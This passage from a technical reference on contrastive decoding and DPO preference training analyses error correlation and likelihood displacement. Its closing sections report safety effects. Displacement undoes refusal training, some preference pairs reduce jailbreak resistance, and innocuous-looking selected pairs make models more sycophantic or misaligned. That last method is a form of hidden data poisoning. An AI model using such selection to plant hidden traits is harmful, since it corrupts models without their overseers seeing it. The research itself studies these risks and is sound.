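Tao and colleagues treat both errors as random, with an average of zero, and assume that the weak model's are typically *k* times as large. They work out two extreme cases, errors that match perfectly and errors that are unrelated. The cases in between depend on the correlation ρ, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated errors. If the strong model's error has a variance (average squared size) of 1, the variance after subtraction is

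$$
V = (1+\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2k^2 - 2\lambda(1+\lambda)\rho k
$$

Subtraction helps when *V* is below 1. Suppose the weak model's errors are twice as large and λ is 0.5.

| Correlation ρ | Variance after subtraction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 3.25 |

Rearranging the formula shows where the threshold lies:

$$
V = 1 - 2\lambda(\rho k - 1) + \lambda^2(1 + k^2 - 2\rho k)
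$$

For a small λ, the last term is negligible, so subtraction helps only if ρ is greater than 1/*k*. The last term is never negative, so if ρ is below that threshold, subtraction doesn't help at any strength.

When the strong model's logit is too high by 1, the weak model's is too high by ρ*k* on average. The condition therefore requires the weak model to exaggerate the strong one's errors.

Passing the threshold guarantees only that some subtraction strength λ helps. With *k* at 2 and ρ at 0.9, the best λ is 0.57, and any λ above 1.14 is worse than no subtraction. With ρ at 0.6, the best λ is only 0.08, which barely reduces the variance, to 0.98.

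A weaker copy lowers the required correlation, which is only 0.25 at *k* = 4. But making a model much worse can make its errors less like the original's. This may be why the smallest GPT-2 worked better as the weak copy than either a larger GPT-2 or a crude trigram model.

### An older rule for combining measurements

Physicists use the same calculation to combine two measurements of one quantity. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (Lista, 2016) describes a method from the 1930s that chooses the weights giving the smallest variance. The less precise measurement gets a negative weight exactly when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller uncertainty to the larger one, which is 1/*k*. Contrastive decoding is a weighted average of this kind, with a weight of −λ on the weak model.

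Below the threshold, the weak model's best weight is positive, so its predictions should be added. If the errors are unrelated and *k* is 2, giving the weak model a fifth of the total weight lowers the variance to 0.8. Subtracting its predictions at a strength of 0.5 raises the variance to 3.25.

Lista warns that when a weight is negative, the combined uncertainty depends strongly on the correlation, so an inaccurate estimate of it can make the result look more certain than it is. Forecasters face a similar problem. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) notes that highly correlated forecasts tend to get negative weights. Forbidding negative weights has the same effect as assuming that the forecasts' errors are less correlated.

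### Contrasting neighbouring checkpoints

Tao and colleagues tested their ideas on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on Chinese questions about law, mathematics or logic, and saved a checkpoint after each of two passes over the data. Their method, EpiCoDe, then has two steps:

1. It extrapolates the weights beyond the later checkpoint, using θ_new = θ_later + μ(θ_later − θ_earlier).
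2. During generation, it subtracts the later checkpoint's predictions from those of the extrapolated model.

The table shows average accuracy over the three subjects, with ten training runs for each. The contrast-only method subtracts the earlier checkpoint's predictions from the later one's.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Extrapolated weights only | Contrast only | EpiCoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 49.8 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
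| Qwen2-1.5B | 52.2 | 53.1 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.3 | 65.0 | 65.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.7 | 55.8 | 57.7 | 58.5 |

EpiCoDe improved on ordinary fine-tuning in 117 of 120 runs, while the contrast alone did so in 95. The weak copy closest to the extrapolated model worked best. When Tao and colleagues instead subtracted the earlier checkpoint's predictions from the extrapolated model's, they often gained little over extrapolation alone. Subtracting the predictions of the model before fine-tuning often gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning, especially in mathematics. They conclude that it matters more for the two models to make similar errors than to differ greatly in ability.

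A smaller model from the same family was a riskier choice of weak copy. With the fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B as the weak copy for Qwen2-7B, accuracy rose by 0.6 points in law and 1.2 in logic but fell by 7.7 in mathematics. Accuracy in two mathematics runs dropped from about 57 to 16 per cent, enough to account for the whole average loss.

These results fit the idea that errors must match, but Tao and colleagues measured neither ρ nor *k*. EpiCoDe's gains are also hard to explain with the variance formula. On the logic questions, weight extrapolation worked best when μ was below 0.01, which makes the extrapolated model almost identical to the later checkpoint. If *k* were 1.01, even perfectly matched errors would shrink by only 1 per cent at a strength of 1.

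The subtraction step added between 0.3 and 2.8 points to the averages, which is unexpected for such small changes in weights. The logits should change almost in proportion to the weight changes, so subtraction at a strength of 1 should do about the same as doubling μ, and the search for the best μ had already covered larger values.

### Two weak teachers and a stronger student

The variance formula describes subtraction during generation. For preference training, Geng and colleagues proved a theorem about logistic regression, in which a model assigns one of two labels to a list of *d* numbers. The correct rule and each model are both directions in *d*-dimensional space. When the inputs are random, a model's error rate is its angle from the correct direction divided by 180 degrees, so a model that is 80 per cent accurate is 36 degrees off.

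Two teachers label the same inputs, and a student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels over the worse one's. The updates cancel where the teachers agree, but when they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's label, even if that label is wrong. On average, the student moves in the direction of the better teacher minus the worse one.

Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between the correct direction and the student, the better (chosen) teacher and the worse (rejected) teacher. Scale each model's direction to length 1, and let *e* be the part perpendicular to the correct direction, which represents the model's errors. A short period of training improves the student if

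$$
\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle > 0
$$

The useful signal is (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²). It grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches the correct rule. The rest is a spurious term, which measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. If they align, training makes the student's errors worse.

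In high dimensions, unrelated errors rarely point in similar directions. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions is typically around 1/√*d*, or about 0.02 when *d* is 2,000. Geng and colleagues consider a student that is 80 per cent accurate and two teachers that are 70 and 60 per cent accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of such pairs of teachers can improve the student, even though both teachers are less accurate.

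The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. If all the errors in this example are perpendicular to each other, the formulas imply that stopping training at the best point would raise the student's accuracy only from 80 to 80.2 per cent. With longer training, the student would accumulate the teachers' errors, and its accuracy would eventually fall to about 57 per cent. The theorem explains how weak teachers can help, but not why the gains from pairs of outside language models were so much larger.

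### When the student prefers its own labels

When a student is trained to prefer its own labels to a weak copy's, the chosen teacher is the student itself. The teacher's errors are then perfectly aligned with the student's, so the high-dimensional argument no longer applies. Geng and colleagues tested this case on Llama models but didn't apply their theorem to it, so the following calculation is this reference's own.

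Let *a* be the student's angle from the correct direction, *b* the weak copy's larger angle, and ρ the cosine between their errors. The condition becomes

$$
\kappa = (\cos a - \cos b)\sin^2 a - \cos a\,(\sin^2 a - \rho\sin a\sin b) > 0
$$

which simplifies to

$$
\rho > \frac{\tan a}{\tan b}
$$

If cos *a* is 0.8 and cos *b* is 0.6, the student is about 80 per cent accurate and the copy about 70 per cent. Tan *a* is then 0.75 and tan *b* is 1.33, so the errors must have a correlation above 0.5625, the ratio of the two tangents.

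This is the same rule as 1/*k*. A classifier's decisions depend on the direction of its weights, not their length, so we can rescale both models until their correct parts have length 1. Their errors then have lengths tan *a* and tan *b*, which makes the copy's errors *k* = tan *b* / tan *a* times as large. In the example, *k* is about 1.78 and 1/*k* is 0.5625.

A copy whose errors are unrelated to the student's would therefore do harm. Training the student to prefer its own labels only reinforces what it already does, while training it to reject the copy's labels pushes it away from everything the copy has learned, including what is correct. That push can be worthwhile only if the copy makes the same errors as the student in exaggerated form.

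The calculation also predicts that reversing the labels reverses the effect of brief training. This agrees with the Llama experiment, where training the model to prefer the sibling's answers turned a small gain into a loss. But a language model is far more complicated than logistic regression, so the agreement doesn't show that the models' errors passed the threshold.

*Neon* (2025) states a related condition for moving an image generator's weights away from those of a copy trained on the generator's own images. The move helps if training on these synthetic images pushes the weights against the direction that training on real images would. If the two directions agree, training on synthetic images would improve the generator, and Neon's reversed step would harm it.

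### Errors that both models share equally

A single correlation averages over errors that behave very differently. The table shows what happens to individual errors at a strength of 0.5.

| Error in the strong model | Error in the weak copy | Error after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

If both models make the same error to the same degree, it cancels in the difference, so subtraction leaves it in the strong model. For example, if both learned a false claim from the same web pages and assign it the same probability, contrasting them won't reveal the error.

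Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent expected by chance. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. Agreement was higher between models that came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size.

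More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers. Improving the weak copy may therefore increase ρ while bringing *k* closer to 1, which makes the threshold harder to pass. At the extreme, a Llama model with vision and a related text-only Llama gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time when both were wrong. But Kim and colleagues counted matching answers, not how strongly each model favoured them, so their figures don't show whether weaker models exaggerate the shared errors.

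Early checkpoints can share errors equally with the finished model for a simple reason. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, treat an image generator's prediction as an average of the relevant training examples it has seen. Suppose an early checkpoint averages *m*₀ examples, and the finished model averages *m*₁, including the same *m*₀. The variance of the difference between them is then proportional to

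$$
\frac{1}{m_0} - \frac{1}{m_1}
$$

For two models trained on separate examples, it would be proportional to the sum of these fractions. The difference is smaller for the checkpoint because errors from the shared examples cancel.

In this simplified picture, the checkpoint's error equals the finished model's error plus an unrelated extra error. That makes ρ*k* exactly 1, so subtracting the checkpoint's prediction can't reduce the error at any strength. Subtracting it can help only if the checkpoint has systematic flaws that training gradually reduces, such as a tendency to repeat phrases, and not just random errors from having seen too few examples.

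To test the cancellation, Backour and colleagues trained a small image generator twice, changing only the random seed. As predicted, the best guidance strength was higher with a checkpoint from the same run than with one from the other. But this held only for checkpoints with at least half of the finished model's training, and the gap was smaller than the formula implies. They attribute this to later training gradually overwriting what the model learned from earlier examples.

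### Changes that exist only in the weak copy

A handicap can also bias the weak copy's predictions in a way that the strong model's are not. In visual contrastive decoding, for example, the noise made the model answer "No" more often. The variance formula omits such biases because it assumes that errors average to zero.

Gu and Hou call a handicap compatible if it matches the strong model's own failures. Consistent with this, guidance repaired damaged image generators only when the generator and its weaker copy had the same kind of damage.

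For a single decision, it is possible to check the direction of the correction without assuming anything about averages or correlations. Let Δ be a token's logit in the strong model minus its logit in the weak copy. *CONCOR* points out that subtraction changes the lead of a true answer *A* over a false answer *B* by

$$
\lambda\,(\Delta_A - \Delta_B)
$$

The true answer gains on the false one only if weakening the model lowered the true answer's logit more than the false one's. Increasing λ, the strength of the subtraction, enlarges this change but can't reverse its direction, so it amplifies wrong corrections as well as right ones.

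This test also differs from the variance formula, which treats any departure from the ideal logit as an error, including too much confidence in the right answer. Such overconfidence matters when a model samples from its probabilities, but does no harm when the model simply picks the most likely answer.

### When extra error improves the picture

Backour and colleagues found that guidance, at the strengths people normally use, improved an image generator's images but made its predictions less accurate. If guidance worked by cancelling errors, the predictions should have become more accurate. At the published setting for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, guidance increased the prediction error at every step, by up to four times. For most of the models they tested, the most accurate setting used no guidance or mixed in some of the weaker prediction.

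Their explanation starts with what the generator learns to predict. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and training rewards the generator for predicting their average. These averages vary less than real images do, and guidance restores the missing variation. If the two models' errors are independent, the guided prediction varies around the correct average in proportion to

$$
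\frac{w^2}{m_1} + \frac{(w-1)^2}{m_0}
$$

where *w* is the guidance weight. This is the variance formula with ρ at 0 and *w* equal to 1 + λ. For logits, the extra variance is harmful. Backour and colleagues argue that it helps an image generator, because the errors vary in the same directions as the plausible clean images.

One method is to choose the weight at which the guided predictions vary as much as the real data. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gives 7.44, close to the published setting of 7.5. The calculated weights for eleven generators of images, video, sound and movement ranked in nearly the same order as the published ones.

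Backour and colleagues also found pairs of models in which each improved when steered away from the other, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, which were trained on different images. Error cancellation can't explain gains in both directions, because steering the better model away from the worse one helps only if ρ exceeds 1/*k*, and the reverse helps only if ρ exceeds *k*, which is impossible when *k* is at least 1. Two other pairs behaved the same way, but some didn't, and the researchers don't know what distinguishes the pairs that did from those that didn't.

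Their account doesn't rule out error cancellation in autoguidance. Most of the published settings they matched are for classifier-free guidance, where the weak prediction also lacks the prompt or label. When Karras and colleagues tuned ImageNet generators for the best image scores, the best weights were smaller than this rule predicts.

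## What do chosen and rejected answers teach besides correctness?

Chosen and rejected answers can teach a model any difference that reliably separates them. In the clearest case, the bold-heading experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 16,384 examples whose prompts asked for bold sections. The same model had written the answers when given a stricter prompt that asked for an exact number of headings, and a script had checked the count.

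| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| Imitating answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| Preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Preferring one answer with 3 to another with 3 | 6.1 |

The equal pairs left the model almost unchanged, so DPO doesn't add headings by itself. The extra headings came from which answer was labeled chosen and which rejected. In one published example, the answer to a question about routes through a network went from 5 headings to 89.

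The DPO loss has no target number of headings. It falls when answers with three headings become more likely relative to answers with two, and making bold type more likely everywhere has that effect. Imitation also produced more headings than its examples when the examples had nine. But only preference training produced a large increase in headings from examples that had fewer than usual.

If the chosen and rejected answers differ in both accuracy and style, training may change the model's style first and most, because a model can learn to add headings anywhere just by making one kind of token more likely, but it can't become more accurate that way.

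### Preferring wrong answers to right ones

*Decomposing the Delta* tests how much correctness matters in mathematics by training Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, wrote both solutions, and a checker confirmed that the chosen one was right and the rejected one wrong. In the second, s1-7B wrote the chosen solution and s1-3B wrote the rejected one, and nobody checked either.

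The two kinds of pairs improved Nemotron-8B by similar amounts. The unchecked solutions were weak, since s1-7B averages 51.4 on the seven mathematics tests and Nemotron-8B averages 71.1 before training. Imitating s1-7B's solutions lowered Nemotron's scores, while imitating DeepSeek-R1's raised them. These results are better evidence that a model can learn from weak pairs than the Olmo 3 results, where the chosen answers came from a model stronger than the student.

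The researchers then used a single model, Nemotron-4B, to write right and wrong solutions to the same 3,500 problems, and paired them so that the chosen and rejected answers covered all four combinations of right and wrong. Every combination, even preferring wrong solutions to right ones, raised Nemotron-8B's mathematics average from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. Preferring right solutions to wrong ones helped most, and preferring one wrong solution to another helped least.

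The researchers conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But this can't easily explain why the model improves both when it is trained to prefer right solutions and when it is trained to prefer wrong ones. If right solutions contain better reasoning on average, training the model to prefer wrong ones should teach it worse reasoning. The same objection applies to any other feature that separates right solutions from wrong ones, because reversing the labels reverses what the model learns about that feature.

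Training the model to prefer right solutions over wrong ones gained 1.9 points, and training it with the labels reversed gained at least 0.8. Suppose each gain is the sum of a general effect, which is the same whichever solution is chosen, and a directional effect, which changes sign when the labels are reversed. The general effect is then at least 1.35 points and the directional effect at most 0.55. By this rough estimate, at least 70 per cent of the 1.9-point gain would not depend on preferring the right solution.

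In the experiment with Llama and a smaller model from the same family, one direction gained 0.4 points and the other lost 0.7, so the directional effect is 0.55 points and the general effect is −0.15. Generic benefits of DPO can therefore explain most of the Nemotron gain but none of the Llama gain.

The choice of checkpoint may contribute to a general gain. The Nemotron researchers kept the best-performing checkpoint from shortly before training converged, which gives every trained model a small advantage over the untrained one. DPO may also have made Nemotron's predictions more decisive, or discouraged habits common to all of Nemotron-4B's solutions.

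The direction seems to matter more on science and other advanced subjects. The untrained model averages about 56.7 on the two tests, MMLU-Pro and TheoremQA.

| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | Average on the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 57.26 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57.09 |
| Right | Right | 56.72 |
| Wrong | Right | 56.63 |

The gains appear only when the rejected solution is wrong, which fits the researchers' suggestion that learning to avoid flawed reasoning transfers better than learning to copy correct solutions. However, the results span about 0.6 points, so the differences could be due to chance.

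### Choosing pairs by the coherence of their steps

If the final answer says little about a pair's value, a closer reading of the reasoning might say more. The researchers had a language model rate each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- *Factuality*: whether the solution uses the values and conditions given in the problem.
- *Strategy coherence*: whether the overall plan suits the problem.
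- *Step coherence*: whether each step follows from the one before.
- *Computational precision*: whether the arithmetic and algebra are free of errors.
- *Signal-to-noise*: how much of the text is useful reasoning instead of repetition or digression.

Researchers started with 16,500 pairs in which s1-32B's solution was chosen over s1-3B's, then trained on only the pairs with the largest difference in each quality. Training on as few as 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2 points on easier mathematics and 2.3 on harder problems. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on the harder problems was within 0.65 points of the 60 per cent reached with the full set.

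Step coherence was the most consistent guide for choosing pairs. But 87 per cent of the top 1,000 pairs by step coherence were also in the top 1,000 by strategy coherence, so the experiment can hardly separate their effects. The researchers also compared the selected pairs with the full set rather than with random subsets of the same size, so a random 5,000 might have done nearly as well.

A second experiment always took the rejected answers from s1-3B but varied the model that wrote the chosen ones, from s1-7B up to a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters. The average difference in step coherence between chosen and rejected answers rose from 0.96 to 2.08. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but scores in science and programming rose steadily. The differences in the other four qualities also grew, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of step coherence either.

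### When both answers become less likely

DPO can make the chosen answer less likely along with the rejected one, which shifts probability to other answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement* and shows that the probability can shift to answers that mean the opposite of the chosen one.

The simplest test used a single training prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement in one word. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

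The explanation lies in the model's final step. Each token *z* has a list of numbers, *W_z*, which the model multiplies with its internal state to get the token's logit. Training on a single pair changes the log-probability of every other token by an amount that depends on

$$
\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}} \rangle
$$

plus a term that is the same for all of them. Suppose there are only two numbers, for how affirmative and how emphatic a word is, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). These values are invented. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, −1), which is a step towards the affirmative. Its product with "Yes" is 0.5, so "Yes" gains on words with a lower product. As with the headings, the model continues in the direction of the difference, and here that direction leads away from the chosen answer.

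For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity. Let *H* be the sum of the model's internal representations over the positions in an answer. Then

$$
\text{CHES} = \langle H_{\text{chosen}},\, H_{\text{rejected}} \rangle - \lVert H_{\text{chosen}} \rVert^2
$$

where CHES stands for *centered hidden embedding similarity*. Razin and colleagues sorted a public preference dataset by this score and trained models on 512 pairs from each of five levels. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen answers lost. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the loss. Two answers can therefore share few words and still be similar in the way that matters here.

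Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, then trained it to prefer refusals. In more than 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. Training lowered Llama's refusal rate on the same requests from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

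Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, which give the model a clear difference to learn.

### When the rejected answer is too good to lose

Displacement may explain why two of the 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models in the delta learning experiments left Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse than before training. Both pairings used the 72-billion-parameter model for the chosen answers and either the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model for the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues found that the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training.

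The quality of the rejected answer matters, as well as the gap between it and the chosen answer. Suppose the student's answers usually score 5 out of 10, the chosen answer scores 9 and the rejected one scores 8. If training makes both of these answers less likely, the student moves away from two answers better than its own. If the rejected answer scores 2 instead, the student loses little by avoiding it.

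But falling probabilities can't be the whole explanation, because they also occur in successful training. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked DPO on four datasets. In each, the probabilities behaved at first as if the loss were making the chosen answers more likely, and later as if it were making both the chosen and rejected answers less likely. Geng and colleagues offer their account as a hypothesis and leave open what makes a positive delta useful.

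Anchored preference optimization, the variant of DPO that SmolLM3 used, controls the direction explicitly. One version, APO-zero, has the loss

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta \log c(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta \log c(y_l)\big)
$$

APO-zero compares each answer's probability with its value at the start of training, so the loss raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. A second version, APO-down, lowers both and suits chosen answers that are worse than what the model already writes.

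### Length, style and repetition

A weaker model's answers usually differ from a stronger model's in visible ways besides correctness. Geng and colleagues read pairs from their best dataset, in which Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones. They described three kinds of difference. In some pairs, only the larger model was right. Asked how many cupcakes are left after a class party, it answered 4, while the smaller model left out the two adults and answered 6. In other pairs, the larger model gave more detail. In the third kind, it wrote out its reasoning while the smaller model gave only a result.

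The rejected answers were also longer. In this dataset they averaged 777 tokens, compared with 709 for the chosen answers. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and the 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, the rejected answers averaged 1,318 tokens and the chosen ones 777. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. A student trained on such pairs could improve by learning not to repeat itself, without becoming more knowledgeable.

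DPO can also lower its loss more easily when rejected answers are longer, because a small change at every token adds up. If each token becomes 1 per cent less likely, the logarithm of *c*(*y*) falls by about 1 for a 100-token answer and by about 10 for a 1,000-token one. Geng and colleagues therefore divided each logarithm by the answer's length, which makes the two changes equal. This removes the arithmetical advantage of length, but the model can still learn which style or length is typical of rejected answers.

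Labels from a judge model can teach the trained model to write longer answers. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, the trained model's answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts were about 200 characters longer than when the labels were based on model size. Geng and colleagues attribute this to such judges' known preference for longer answers. The extra length probably also lowered the model's AlpacaEval 2 score, which includes a correction for length.

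### Changing only what needs to change

Another way to remove unwanted differences is to make one answer by editing the other. In CLAIR, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' version of this, Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes the rejected answer, and GPT-4 Turbo revises it into the chosen one while keeping most of the text. In the control, "Stronger Preferred", GPT-4 Turbo writes the chosen answer from scratch, so the chosen answers come from the same strong model in both cases.

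The table shows the change in accuracy on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Changes are in points relative to accuracy before training, averaged over 18 checkpoints.

| Pairs | Training | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited answers (CLAIR) | DPO | −1.7 | 2.8 |
| Edited answers (CLAIR) | APO-zero | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Rewritten answers | DPO | −6.9 | −4.4 |
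| Rewritten answers | imitation only | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama's own answers, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | DPO | 0.6 | 2.7 |

With DPO, training on edited answers scored 5 to 7 points higher than training on rewritten ones. The rewritten answers did harm when used in preference pairs but helped when the model was trained to imitate them, so the answers themselves weren't bad. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the model learned irrelevant differences between GPT-4 Turbo's writing and its own.

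Edited pairs did better than ranked pairs of the model's own answers only when APO-zero replaced DPO. The researchers emphasise the best APO-zero checkpoint's gain of 7.65 points on the June version of the test, but they picked that checkpoint by its score on the same test. Editing also did not keep the length constant. The reviser was instructed to make answers clearer, more correct and more engaging, and after DPO on the edited pairs, the model's AlpacaEval 2 answers were 966 characters longer.

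These results seem to conflict with the finding that similar answers cause displacement. The difference is partly that CHES measures similarity in the model's internal representations, not in wording. But an edited answer may well be similar to the original in both ways, and DPO could then lower its probability. That would explain why CLAIR needed APO-zero, which raises the chosen answer's probability. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

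For vision-language models, *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) matches the chosen and rejected answers more closely. GPT-4o creates the rejected answer by inserting one error into a correct one, such as changing "four planes" to "six planes". On average, the two answers differ by 6 words, and their lengths differ by 3 tokens. In POVID, where GPT-4V also inserted mistakes but changed more of the text, the averages are 30 words and 16 tokens.

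When trained on POVID's pairs, the model soon distinguished chosen from rejected answers perfectly. It improved more slowly on the edited pairs and never distinguished them perfectly. Wadhawan and colleagues take this as a sign that POVID's pairs let the model rely on length and style. Curci and colleagues saw the same combination of easy separation and small gains in text models.

The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 averaged 43.8 on ten tests before training, 44.8 after training with POVID and 46.0 after training with the edited pairs. Training it to imitate only the correct answers lowered the average to 42.7, so the contrast with the rejected answers produced the gain. However, half of that gain came from one test of open-ended answers, and POVID also uses different questions and a different number of pairs. The edited pairs raised the average of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a stronger model, by only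 0.6 points.

Even these pairs had a side effect. Vision-language models tend to answer "Yes" too often, so the researchers balanced the "Yes" and "No" answers in their data. On NaturalBench, which uses deliberately confusing pairs of pictures and questions, the trained models began to answer "No" more often than "Yes". Wadhawan and colleagues attribute this to better perception, but better perception alone shouldn't make a model favour "No".

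### Effects on safety

Geng and colleagues also gave their Tülu models six safety tests. Three measure whether a model refuses unsafe requests, and three measure whether it resists *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around its refusals. The last column shows how much better the chosen model resists jailbreaks than the rejected one.

| Preference data | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Chosen model's lead in resistance |
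|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 90.1 | |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 6.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 | |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | −13.5 |

Refusals hardly changed, but resistance to jailbreaks fell with every dataset, and it fell most with the pairs that most improved general ability. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, so these pairs teach a model to be easier to jailbreak, much as the Olmo 3 pairs taught a model to give in to users.

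That can't explain the Llama result. The larger Llama resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one, yet training the student to prefer the larger model's answers still lowered its resistance by 8 points. Geng and colleagues suggest that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all four datasets share, don't bring out useful differences in safety. General improvement may also lower resistance. The more a dataset raised the student's average ability, the more it lowered the student's resistance. A model that follows instructions better may also follow a jailbreak better, though four datasets are too few to establish this.

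### Traits that no reader can see

Some differences between chosen and rejected answers aren't visible in the text. In 2025 Anthropic described *subliminal learning*, in which a model with a preference for a certain animal generates lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers develops the same preference. The preference didn't transfer reliably when the two models were built from different base models.

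Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found that preference labels alone can carry such a trait. Qwen 2.5 7B, with no special instructions, wrote five continuations for each list of numbers. A second copy of the model, acting as judge, scored each continuation *y* by

$$
\Delta s(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{"you love cats"}) - \log p(y \mid \text{neutral prompt})
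$$

where the quoted words stand for a longer system prompt. The continuation with the highest score became the chosen answer and the one with the lowest score the rejected answer. The score is a contrast between two versions of one network, as in contrastive decoding, but here it picks the training data.

After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than in a control trained on neutrally scored pairs. With the labels reversed, it was 7.9 points lower than in the control. This 13.3-point gap shrank to 1.2 points when the student only imitated the chosen or the rejected lists. The effect was much weaker for pandas, and Magistrali and colleagues struggled to get consistent results across animals. They describe each label as carrying one bit of information, although picking the best and worst of five answers can carry up to about four bits.

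Ordinary preference data can also carry hidden traits. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) developed a way to select existing pairs that favour a trait without appearing to concern it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied this method to a public collection of 740,000 candidate pairs. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model scored the pairs, and the researchers kept 25,000 that seemed unrelated to flattery or harmful behaviour. DPO on these pairs made several models more sycophantic or more misaligned than DPO on a random selection did. Unlike the number lists, the selected pairs worked across models of different origins.

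Someone chose these pairs to transmit a trait, unlike the usual pairs from a strong and a weak model. But a strong model's answers may differ from a weak one's in many small ways that point in a consistent direction, and checking each answer for errors wouldn't reveal them. The same researchers therefore use a method called SALVE to search for the hidden trait directly. It looks for a written instruction that would lower the DPO loss on the pairs without any training, and that instruction describes what the pairs would teach.
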